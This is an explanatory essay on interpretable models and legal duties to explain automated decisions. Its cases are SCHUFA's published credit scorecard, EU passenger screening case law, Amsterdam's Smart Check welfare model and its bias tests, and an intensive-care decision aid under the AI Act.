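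With SHAP, a feature's share of a prediction could differ from the effect of changing that feature. Here the two are the same, because the points for one criterion don't depend on the others. The short stay gives her 63 fewer points than a ten-year one would, whatever else is in her file. However, one action, such as applying for a card, can affect several criteria. If a person has an unpaid default, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company about the default instead.

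### How developers build a scorecard

A points table of this kind is called a scorecard, and lenders used them long before machine learning became common. Developers usually derive one from logistic regression:

1. Divide each feature into bands, such as no inquiries, one, two, and three or more.
2. Use past cases to fit log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ + … + bₘ. Here p is the probability that a person pays, b₀ is a constant, and each other b is the coefficient for the band she falls into on one feature.
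3. Multiply the coefficients by a fixed number, shift them so that the worst band of each feature gets a convenient minimum, and round.

If the developers want 40 extra points to double the odds of payment, p / (1 − p), they multiply each coefficient by a fixed number, 40 / ln 2, which is about 57.7. If the coefficient for "no inquiries" is 0.5 higher than the one for "three or more", having no inquiries earns 0.5 × 57.7, or about 29, more points than having three or more.

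A short scorecard is inherently interpretable because a person can run the model by adding up the points. It is simple because it groups values into bands and leaves out interactions between criteria, but both can reduce accuracy. In the earlier loan example, a short credit history mattered only for people who used most of their credit. A plain scorecard could not express that rule unless the developers added the combination as a separate criterion.

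### Does a readable model predict worse?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Institutions usually accept the risk of a wrong explanation because they think a readable model would predict less well, which Rudin considers a myth for tables with meaningful columns, the kind of data that credit agencies hold. Many different models often predict about equally well on such data, and some of them are likely to be simple.

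Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the commercial system that scores US defendants. A model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well interpretable ones do on the same task.

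In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several, including random forests, predicted better than logistic regression. This is some evidence against Rudin's view but does not refute it, since logistic regression is only one kind of interpretable model, and she expects developers to put work into choosing and preparing the features. Still, a lender with millions of loans may care about a small gain in accuracy, and cannot assume that a simple model will match a complex one without testing both.

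SCHUFA's own account contains evidence for both sides. Andre Muhle, who heads the department responsible for the models, told journalists that recent data alone would have improved the score significantly. Removing features that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, then cancelled this gain. SCHUFA also preferred features whose risk rises steadily, because sudden jumps are difficult to justify to a customer. The risk was not especially high up to the fifth bank contract, for example, but jumped at the sixth.

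So SCHUFA expected the new score to predict about as well as the old ones, but worse than a score built on the same recent data without regard for readability. It gave no figures for either comparison, although Muhle promised an outside scientific assessment. The milder of Rudin's proposals would be useful here in reverse. If SCHUFA published the score's accuracy with and without the readability requirement, outsiders could judge how much accuracy it gave up for a readable table.

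### How much of the change came from the law

The project had been running since 2022, before the CJEU ruled, so the ruling cannot have prompted it. But the Wiesbaden court had referred OQ's case in October 2021, so SCHUFA already knew it might face stricter rules. Politicians had also criticised the company, and Birkholz admitted that its online score simulator could not satisfy anyone while there were so many scores to simulate.

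SCHUFA gives other reasons for the change. Its old industry scores dated from 2016, and people had since begun to take out more very small loans and to use comparison websites. It also says that people want to understand and control their data. Some of the changes have more to do with the new borrowing habits than with transparency. SCHUFA now counts several credit card inquiries within 28 days as one, whereas the old scores counted every inquiry made through a comparison website. It also says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40 per cent in the bank score to around 20 per cent. This roughly matches the points table, in which the two criteria for inquiries are worth up to 117 and 99 of the 999 points, or about 22 per cent together.

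The law probably explains why SCHUFA had to become more open, but not why it chose this form. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to an explanation on request, and the CJEU has never required a company to publish its weights. Birkholz also ruled out complex AI models because they would make the scores harder to explain, so the demand for explanations did influence the choice of model, as Goodman and Flaxman had predicted in 2016.

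### What people complained about once they could see the criteria

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses reports that consumer advice centres wrote between March and May 2026. Advisers write these reports about particularly striking cases, and the vzbv warns that they cannot show how common a problem is. They also leave out anyone who looked up her points and was satisfied. But they do show which questions the table left open.

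Many people wanted to know why their rating had dropped when nothing in their lives had changed. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts had a score of 695. Savings are not among the table's twelve criteria, which partly explains his score. But the table cannot explain why a rating dropped, because that would require comparing the table with the old formula, which SCHUFA has not published. People who asked often received only general information about the method.

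Another man thought SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move to his current address, an entry worth up to 94 points. The company would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and did not tell him where the date had come from. Unlike OQ, who could not have known whether any entry in her file mattered, he knew that this one did and could see the apparent error, but he still did not get it corrected.

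Other complaints were about the rules themselves, such as losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank. One man asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary facts of being young as risks. SCHUFA says it does not use age, but a 22-year-old who opened an account at 18 gets 23 of the 69 possible points for it and cannot have held a credit card for fifteen years. The company replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "outstanding" score. That figure is relevant, but it does not show whether the other third score lower because they are bad risks or because they are young.

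Publication can also change what people do. Some people told advisers that they now felt obliged to avoid switching providers. The vzbv had warned in 2025 that if a score penalises moving house, people who understand it have a reason not to move, even though staying does not help them pay their bills. A secret score would not have this effect, but the vzbv prefers to remove criteria that have no direct link to payment.

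### A published score that most companies were not using

The table explains a refusal only if the company used the new score. SCHUFA says that about 25 per cent of the companies that previously used its industry scores now use the new one, as do eight of its 100 largest customers. It expects these figures to rise to about 50 per cent and 25 of the 100 largest by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so the transition lasts until the end of 2028.

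Until then, a person may look up her 700 points after a refusal that was based on an old industry score. Jäger quotes Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, who objects that people cannot tell which score a company used or how SCHUFA calculated it. The basic score had the same problem. The points accurately describe one model, but the GDPR requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to the person, which may have been a different model.

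Some companies also receive more than the published score. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) describes research that found SCHUFA using scores that consumers cannot see. The allegations come from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and SCHUFA rejects them, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). Companies can obtain additional creditworthiness data on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). Banks may also add their own information, such as income and spending. Even when a bank uses the new score, the table does not show the applicant how many points the bank requires or what else it considered.

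### New duties since November 2026

Two sets of rules that took effect on 20 November 2026 address parts of this problem. The first, from the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, binds the lender. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision.

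The threshold for this right is lower than in the GDPR. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that automated processing only has to be involved, so nobody needs to prove that the lender drew strongly on a score. The right covers consumer credit, so it would not have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract. Lenders must also explain assessments that may rest on someone else's model. A bank that uses the published score can go through the table with the customer, but one that still uses an old industry score has to get the explanation from SCHUFA, which gives the bank a reason to switch sooner.

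The second set of rules is section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. Parliament passed the section as part of the law implementing the Directive. The vzbv describes it as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany, so it responds to the doubt the Wiesbaden court raised about the older section. It sets requirements for transparency and for the data scores may use, while people still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR. Schaaf (2026) writes in *Schufa* that the company must now disclose what influences its score most.

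SCHUFA had already published more than that for the new score. The duty would matter most for the old scores that companies may use until 2028. In June, the vzbv asked whether section 37a would reliably cover every external score. An earlier draft, which lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed in 2024, would also have banned the use of bank transaction information and several kinds of data with no direct link to payment. The vzbv had urged the next government to keep those bans.

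### Do applicants need a justification instead?

Górski argues that the right in Article 18(8) should mean more than a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, or how someone reaches a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, or the reasons that support it. A judge has to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to explain what happened in her brain as she decided the case. If she relied on an expert, she cannot simply say that the expert decided. Likewise, a bank should not be able to answer an applicant by pointing to SCHUFA's score.

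On this view, methods such as LIME and SHAP describe the context of discovery for developers. Even with the source code or exact weights, an applicant would not know what she can do or whether the bank treated her properly. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies with the duty to explain but the customer is no better off. He wants "justifiable AI", meaning systems whose decisions come with the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and a chain of reasoning that the applicant and a supervisory authority can examine. He cites studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret explanations that highlighted influential passages of text. Those findings suggest that technical explanations confuse outsiders, but they concern lawyers and documents, and a table of twelve numbers is much easier to follow.

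SCHUFA's table is therefore a good test of his claim that weights are of no use to consumers. The tenant can use them to check her entries and to decide when to apply for a credit card. She also learns that SCHUFA gives her no points for her address, and she can dispute that. The Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". She, the vzbv or an authority could ask a court whether three months in a new flat is such a circumstance. While the criteria were secret, they could only have guessed that the score depended on it.

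A justification without the computation would also be easy to abuse. Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justification from the applicant's file and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. But a bank could produce persuasive, lawful reasons for refusing the tenant that had nothing to do with why her application failed. She can protect herself against this by comparing the reasons with the points.

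Górski is right, however, that showing the points does not justify them. SCHUFA says a person's flat is relevant to their finances because, statistically, people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties. Its page on the criterion gives no figures, which the tenant would need to judge whether 63 points is a reasonable penalty. Even with those figures, the bank would still have to justify applying that penalty to someone who moved for a job and has paid every bill.

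## Public screening: passenger data and Amsterdam's welfare check

Public authorities also use automated screening to decide whom to investigate. An air passenger or welfare applicant may not learn that a computer flagged her until an official questions her, if she learns it at all. European courts have responded to opaque screening by restricting which systems authorities may use. The city of Amsterdam tried to build a model that its staff and critics could understand.

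### How air passenger screening works

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking records to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. These passenger name records (PNR data) include contact details, itinerary, means of payment and baggage. The unit looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime by running an automated check on everyone who flies between the EU and a non-EU country, whether or not there is any reason to suspect them. Member states can extend the check to flights within the EU.

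The computer compares each record with databases, such as lists of wanted people. It also applies "pre-determined criteria", which are meant to catch people the police do not yet know about. The European Commission, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), describes these as search criteria that draw on past and current investigations and pick out passengers who fit "certain abstract profiles". A criterion might flag people who pay cash for a one-way ticket on a particular route.

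Officers must review every match before they pass it on to the police or another authority. In 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of every six people flagged by the computer were false alarms.

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the law that introduced this system in Belgium, and the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The GDPR does not cover the authorities' use of data to fight crime, so its right to an explanation did not apply. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), in case C-817/19, relied on the directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

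### From opacity to the loss of a remedy

The Court started with the word "pre-determined". Criteria that a system can change while it runs are not determined in advance, so the Court concluded that the directive rules out self-learning systems that can alter the criteria, or their weights, "without human intervention or review".

It then gave a reason that does not depend on that word: the opacity of artificial intelligence might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. An officer reviewing the match would have no reasoning to examine, so the review could become pointless. A passenger who suspected that the system had singled her out because of her ethnic origin could not show this to a judge. She might therefore lose her right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the Charter.

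In the passenger case, the Court considered what happens if nobody can explain a model, and barred the technology from passenger screening. Three years later, in CK's case, it left that question open.

The two parts of the reasoning cover slightly different systems. Developers often train a model once and leave it unchanged until they replace it. Such a model does not rewrite its own criteria, but if it is a large neural network, officers and judges will find it just as hard to understand. A short points table that adjusted its own weights every night would be readable but would still break the rule. It is unclear from the judgment whether a unit may use a complex model that stays fixed, though the argument about remedies seems equally strong against one.

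The Court also held that the authorities need not show a passenger the remaining criteria while they are dealing with her case, but she must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must also be able to examine both, unless state security is at risk.

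Readable criteria can still discriminate or produce false alarms. The Court required the units to avoid criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if the wording is neutral. The criteria must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances, and the units must revise them regularly to reduce false alarms. As far as the judgment records, the existing system had produced its false alarms without a self-learning model. The Court accepted that error rate because officers check the matches, and said that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on their doing this properly.

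### Other courts, other grounds

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, had restricted self-learning systems in 2018 over concerns about who controls their rules. A group of senators had challenged a new data protection law that let administrative bodies take more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The court's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the law on conditions. The responsible body must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to a person in detail and in an intelligible form how it was applied to her. It may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. The restriction is narrower than the CJEU's because it covers only decisions that no official takes part in.

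The Dutch system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), combined data from different public bodies to detect benefit and tax fraud. Nobody outside the government could examine it. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), the people with the highest scores were labelled "worth investigating", and officials could then search their files, visit their homes or call them to a hearing.

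In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the judges accepted that detecting fraud is a "pressing social need" but found no "fair balance" between that aim and the intrusion on privacy. The lack of transparency weighed heavily in the ruling. The government had withheld the risk model and its indicators, and the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that the judges therefore could not check the government's description of the system. SyRI might have been a simple set of rules, opaque only because the government kept them secret.

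### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Scorecards are among the easiest models to read, but that did not keep these factors out of this one.

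Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* followed the new project and published their findings in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the main article. When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may send it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

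Smart Check was supposed to take over the first step. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city estimated that the model could spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

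The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, whether she had applied for or received benefits before, and how many addresses the city had on file for her. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of *additive model*. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced a widely used software package for such models, describes the aim as matching the accuracy of complex methods while remaining intelligible. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model has the form

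log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- p is the predicted probability, here that an application is worth investigating.
- β₀ is a starting value, the same for everyone.
- Each fᵢ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature xᵢ at every value it can take.
- Each fᵢⱼ gives an extra contribution for a particular combination of two features. Developers can include a few of these or none.

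SCHUFA's table has the same basic structure, with points in place of curves and no combination terms.

*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes how the program learns the curves. It proceeds roughly like this:

1. Fit a very small decision tree that looks at one feature only, such as assets.
2. Work out what errors remain, and fit another small tree to them with the next feature.
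3. Go through all the features in turn, many times over.
4. Add up all the trees for each feature. The result is that feature's curve, which rises and falls in steps.

The program repeats this on different random samples of the data and averages the results, which smooths the curves. The variation between samples shows how uncertain each part of a curve is.

Suppose a much simplified model, with invented numbers, scores a welfare applicant who has three addresses on file:

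| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.2 |
| Assets | +0.3 |
| Number of addresses | +0.4 |
| Earlier benefits | −0.1 |
| Assets and addresses in combination | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **0.5** |

A total of 0.5 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62, so she would be investigated at Amsterdam's threshold. If she had only one address, and that contributed −0.1 and the combination added nothing, her total would be −0.1 and her score 0.48. An investigator can see that the addresses put her over the threshold and check first whether they are correct. As with SCHUFA's points, these numbers are the model's own calculation.

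An auditor can also print each curve and look for something odd, such as a sudden jump at a particular amount of savings. A combination of two features appears as a coloured grid. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, which they used to see how Smart Check would score a hypothetical applicant.

Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from the starting value leaves every prediction the same. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that developers therefore usually shift each curve until its average is zero. The +0.4 is then relative to an average person in the data. If those data are the training cases, that person is someone the city had already investigated.

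*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that an expert may be unable to justify what a transparent model has learned. For example, an inspector could see from the curve for earlier benefits that the model treated past recipients as a higher risk, but not whether they made more mistakes or caseworkers had searched their files more thoroughly.

### What the bias tests found

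That question was serious because the city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn to flag its members too often. The city also admitted that labeling cases "investigation-worthy" had been partly subjective. Leaving nationality out of the inputs could not prevent the model from learning such bias, since other features may be more common among people of one nationality than another.

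Testing the model for bias required the outcomes for each group. Amsterdam ran it on welfare applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

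Whether a model counts as biased also depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model in its methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of those flagged were flagged wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
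| What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of those who needed no investigation did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

Equalising that measure would still have left a large gap in another. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others needed no investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant with a correct application would have had a 28 per cent chance of being flagged (15 / 53), and a non-Dutch applicant a 37 per cent chance (15 / 40). No adjustment can make all these measures equal while the groups differ in the share of applications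 that need investigating. The true difference was also uncertain, because the labels came from officials' judgements.

To correct the bias, the developers gave some training cases more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have about 50 investigation-worthy cases. Among the remaining people, those with a Western nationality get the lower weight and those with a non-Western nationality get the higher one. The model is then less likely to treat features that are common among people with a non-Western nationality as signs of a problem.

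After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. In internal tests the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap in the second measure had grown substantially, as had the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women.

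### The live pilot

The city piloted the reweighted model on real applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse, or from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register. The entry stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. An investigator would check every flagged application, and another employee would make the final decision on the benefit.

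When the model processed nearly 1,600 applications, neither statement proved true. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and an application it flagged was about as likely to contain a real problem as one picked by a caseworker. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

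A plausible explanation for the excess of investigations is that more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose that 7 per cent of applications really deserved investigation and that half the training cases did. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27 to 1, in the training data. If the features otherwise work in the same way, the odds among ordinary applicants are 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93, which gives a probability of about 9 per cent. The model would be flagging people who had very likely done nothing wrong. Lighthouse points out that a higher threshold could have dealt with this.

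The reversed bias is harder to explain. The 15 curves were the same ones that had passed the earlier tests. Reading them would not have shown that women would be wrongly flagged more often, because that depended on who applied that summer and what investigators found in their files.

### Who stopped Smart Check

People whose applications the system would screen had objected long before the pilot. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its comments led the developers to cut the number of features and remove age. The readable model was useful here because members could argue about particular inputs. In March 2022 they asked the city to drop the whole experiment, but the city continued. The members had argued that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate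 because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

In Bovens's terms, the Participation Council could question the city but could not impose consequences. The elected city council could, but its members learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, had to answer to the city council, and in late November 2023 he told its members he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that some parties would have been right to criticise him for it.

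His staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. The project manager, Paul de Koning, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

This decision involved no court and required no explanation of an individual score. It rested on a count of wrong flags by group, which a city could also produce for an opaque model. Amsterdam's openness allowed outsiders to check the count. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Outsiders therefore had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not reproduce its original division between training and test data. Even so, this was more information than CK or the judges in the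 SyRI case could obtain.

Smart Check would probably have satisfied the CJEU's test for self-learning systems, because only its developers could change the weights and investigators could see the reasons for each flag. It would have had more trouble meeting the requirement that neutral criteria not disadvantage a protected group, and a model's form does not show whether it meets this requirement.

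### What excluding a model gives up

One objection to the CJEU's approach is that it sacrifices accuracy. When five out of six matches are wrong, a system that learned from the officers' corrections might spare many innocent travellers an investigation. The Court did not weigh this possibility, but it did require the units to learn from experience when they revise the criteria. They can therefore still use the corrections, though more slowly and with a person approving each change.

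How much this reduces accuracy depends on how well readable models perform. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which explainable boosting machines did about as well as XGBoost, a leading opaque method. Those tests concern credit, though, and are weak evidence about detecting rare crimes among millions of passengers. In Amsterdam, a more complex model would have learned from the same 3,400 files and the same doubtful labels, so it probably would not have avoided the pilot's problems.

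The objection that human officials are opaque too is harder to answer. While testing Smart Check, the city tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Nobody can plot how a caseworker weighs each factor or rerun her judgment on an altered application. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems "to a higher standard than human agents". Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping the pilot was itself a decision to return to a biased process.

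There are some reasons to hold a model to a stricter standard than a caseworker. A caseworker can say what she was thinking, although her answer may be inaccurate, and her prejudices affect only the files she handles, whereas a faulty model applies the same fault to every application in the city. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it almost impossible to rule out discrimination by an algorithm entirely, and finds it hard to say whether governments should therefore stop using algorithms to detect fraud. But this doesn't justify leaving caseworkers unexamined. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council who opposed Smart Check, said that her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory as well.

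According to the draft of a 2024 letter from the City of Amsterdam to its council (*Raadsinformatiebrief*), the city's main safeguards for that process are a second employee who checks each decision and optional training about prejudice. Between 2021 and 2023 the city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people. It did not sort them by type, and only four complaint descriptions had included the word "discrimination" since 2020. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

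## An intensive-care decision aid: explanations for the professional who oversees a model

Officers check the matches that passenger screening produces, and investigators were supposed to check the applications that Smart Check flagged. Both systems relied on a person to catch the model's mistakes. The AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and developers often give the overseer an explanation to help. Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether explanations help, because researchers can compare what doctors decide with a known diagnosis.

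### Deciding who can leave intensive care

When an intensive care unit is full and another patient needs a bed, a coordinator has to decide who can move to an ordinary ward. Experienced doctors rely partly on intuition to judge whether a patient is stable. The decision sometimes falls to assistant doctors, who have less experience.

Hummel and colleagues studied a decision aid, still in development, that estimates for coordinators how much longer each patient will stay in intensive care, how likely she is to die, and how likely she is to need readmission. The aid does not suggest whom to move. A deep neural network calculates the estimates from data such as heart rate, oxygen saturation, and whether the patient is on a ventilator. It was trained on patient records from 2017 to 2024.

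Two of the five team members work for the company that is building the aid. Two others, a former appeals court judge and a computer scientist, had advised their government during the negotiations on the AI Act. The fifth, a professor of information systems, checked the analysis from outside. The developers held a workshop with clinicians, interviewed several of them and followed one on her rounds. Most of the clinicians know little about machine learning. They needed explanations that were easy to understand and use, and that would help them judge when to trust a prediction. The team worried most that the model would predict a short stay for a patient who was very ill.

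Because the developers retrain the network and may change its structure, they wanted explanation methods that would still work afterwards. They considered SHAP, LIME and two gradient-based methods. Their example is a SHAP heatmap with a row for each of the five most important features and a column for each point in time over roughly the last 15 hours. Red cells show where a feature lengthened the predicted stay, and green cells show where it shortened it.

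Suppose the row for oxygen saturation turns from red to green at 3 a.m. The coordinator can see that this improvement shortened the prediction. If she knows that a nurse turned up the patient's oxygen supply then, she has a reason to doubt the prediction. The best argument for showing her an explanation is that she may know things about the patient that were not in the network's input.

The heatmap would not show her a problem in the training data. Clinicians decided when past stays ended, and in a crowded week they may have ended a stay earlier than the patient's condition justified. The network could learn to predict those decisions rather than how long patients needed intensive care. As with the credit models, retraining can also reorder closely related features on the heatmap, even if the patient has not changed. Hummel and colleagues do not report testing whether clinicians make better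 decisions with the heatmap.

### What the company must tell the hospital

If the aid is a high-risk system, the company is its provider and the hospital its deployer. Article 13 of the AI Act then requires the company to make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to supply instructions that are correct, complete and comprehensible to the hospital (European Commission, *Article 13*, text as amended in July 2026).

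The decision aid's instructions would have to state how accurate the predictions were in testing and what could make them less accurate, such as a change in the hospital's mix of patients. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups, since the average error could be one day overall but four days for transplant patients. The company must also describe any changes to the system that it planned before the initial assessment, which matters because it intends to keep retraining the network.

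One item the instructions must include, but only "where applicable", is a description of the system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". The provider of a system without an explanation feature would have nothing to report under this item, although the general duty of transparency would still apply.

### What the coordinator must be able to do

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system while it is in use. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

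- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the hospital's duty to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. An assistant doctor who understood the heatmap but did not dare to contradict the prediction would lack the authority this requires. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the aid endangers patients.

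Monitoring this aid is difficult because its predictions can affect how long patients stay. If coordinators move patients whose predicted stay is short, the aid could appear more accurate than it is. The hospital would learn more by counting how many of those patients had to return to intensive care.

### Why the Act names no technique

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions SHAP, heatmaps or any other method. The same rules have to fit hiring software, credit scores and medical devices, and a list of approved methods would soon go out of date. Article 14 gives interpretation tools only as an example of what the overseer may take into account. A company could therefore rely on a readable model, or on training and clear error figures. Technical standards are to supply more detail.

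The disadvantage is that a company can present a heatmap as an oversight measure without evidence that it improves oversight. Hummel and colleagues think SHAP could reduce the risk that clinicians follow predictions uncritically, but they warn developers not to "XAI-wash" unsuitable systems. They point out that the Act does not specify how certain a prediction must be before a coordinator acts on it, or how the aid should show her that certainty.

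They also find that the Act neglects the people who use these systems. The information under Article 13 goes to the hospital, and neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires the company to ask clinicians what they need. Neither covers the conversation in which a doctor explains to a patient why she is being moved. But the abilities listed in Article 14 come close to what the clinicians wanted, because they have to interpret the aid's output and guard against automation bias to trust it when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

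The Act makes providers mostly responsible for awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning on the screen will do little for a doctor who has ten minutes to free a bed. The hospital controls her workload and can give her more time, but the provider cannot.

### How the medical device rules fit in

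The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is part of a product that an independent inspector, called a *notified body*, must assess under certain EU safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring.

Hummel and colleagues thought it unclear whether the decision aid is a medical device, but concluded that it would not need a notified body either way. They placed it in Annex III, under systems that evaluate people's eligibility for healthcare services. The company could then assess the aid itself, and the hospital would have to examine its effects on patients' fundamental rights before using it.

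Both conclusions are open to question. The aid predicts how long a patient will stay, and the coordinator decides whether that patient still qualifies for the bed. Under the MDR, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a notified body. Much therefore depends on whether moving a patient out of intensive care counts as treatment or as bed management.

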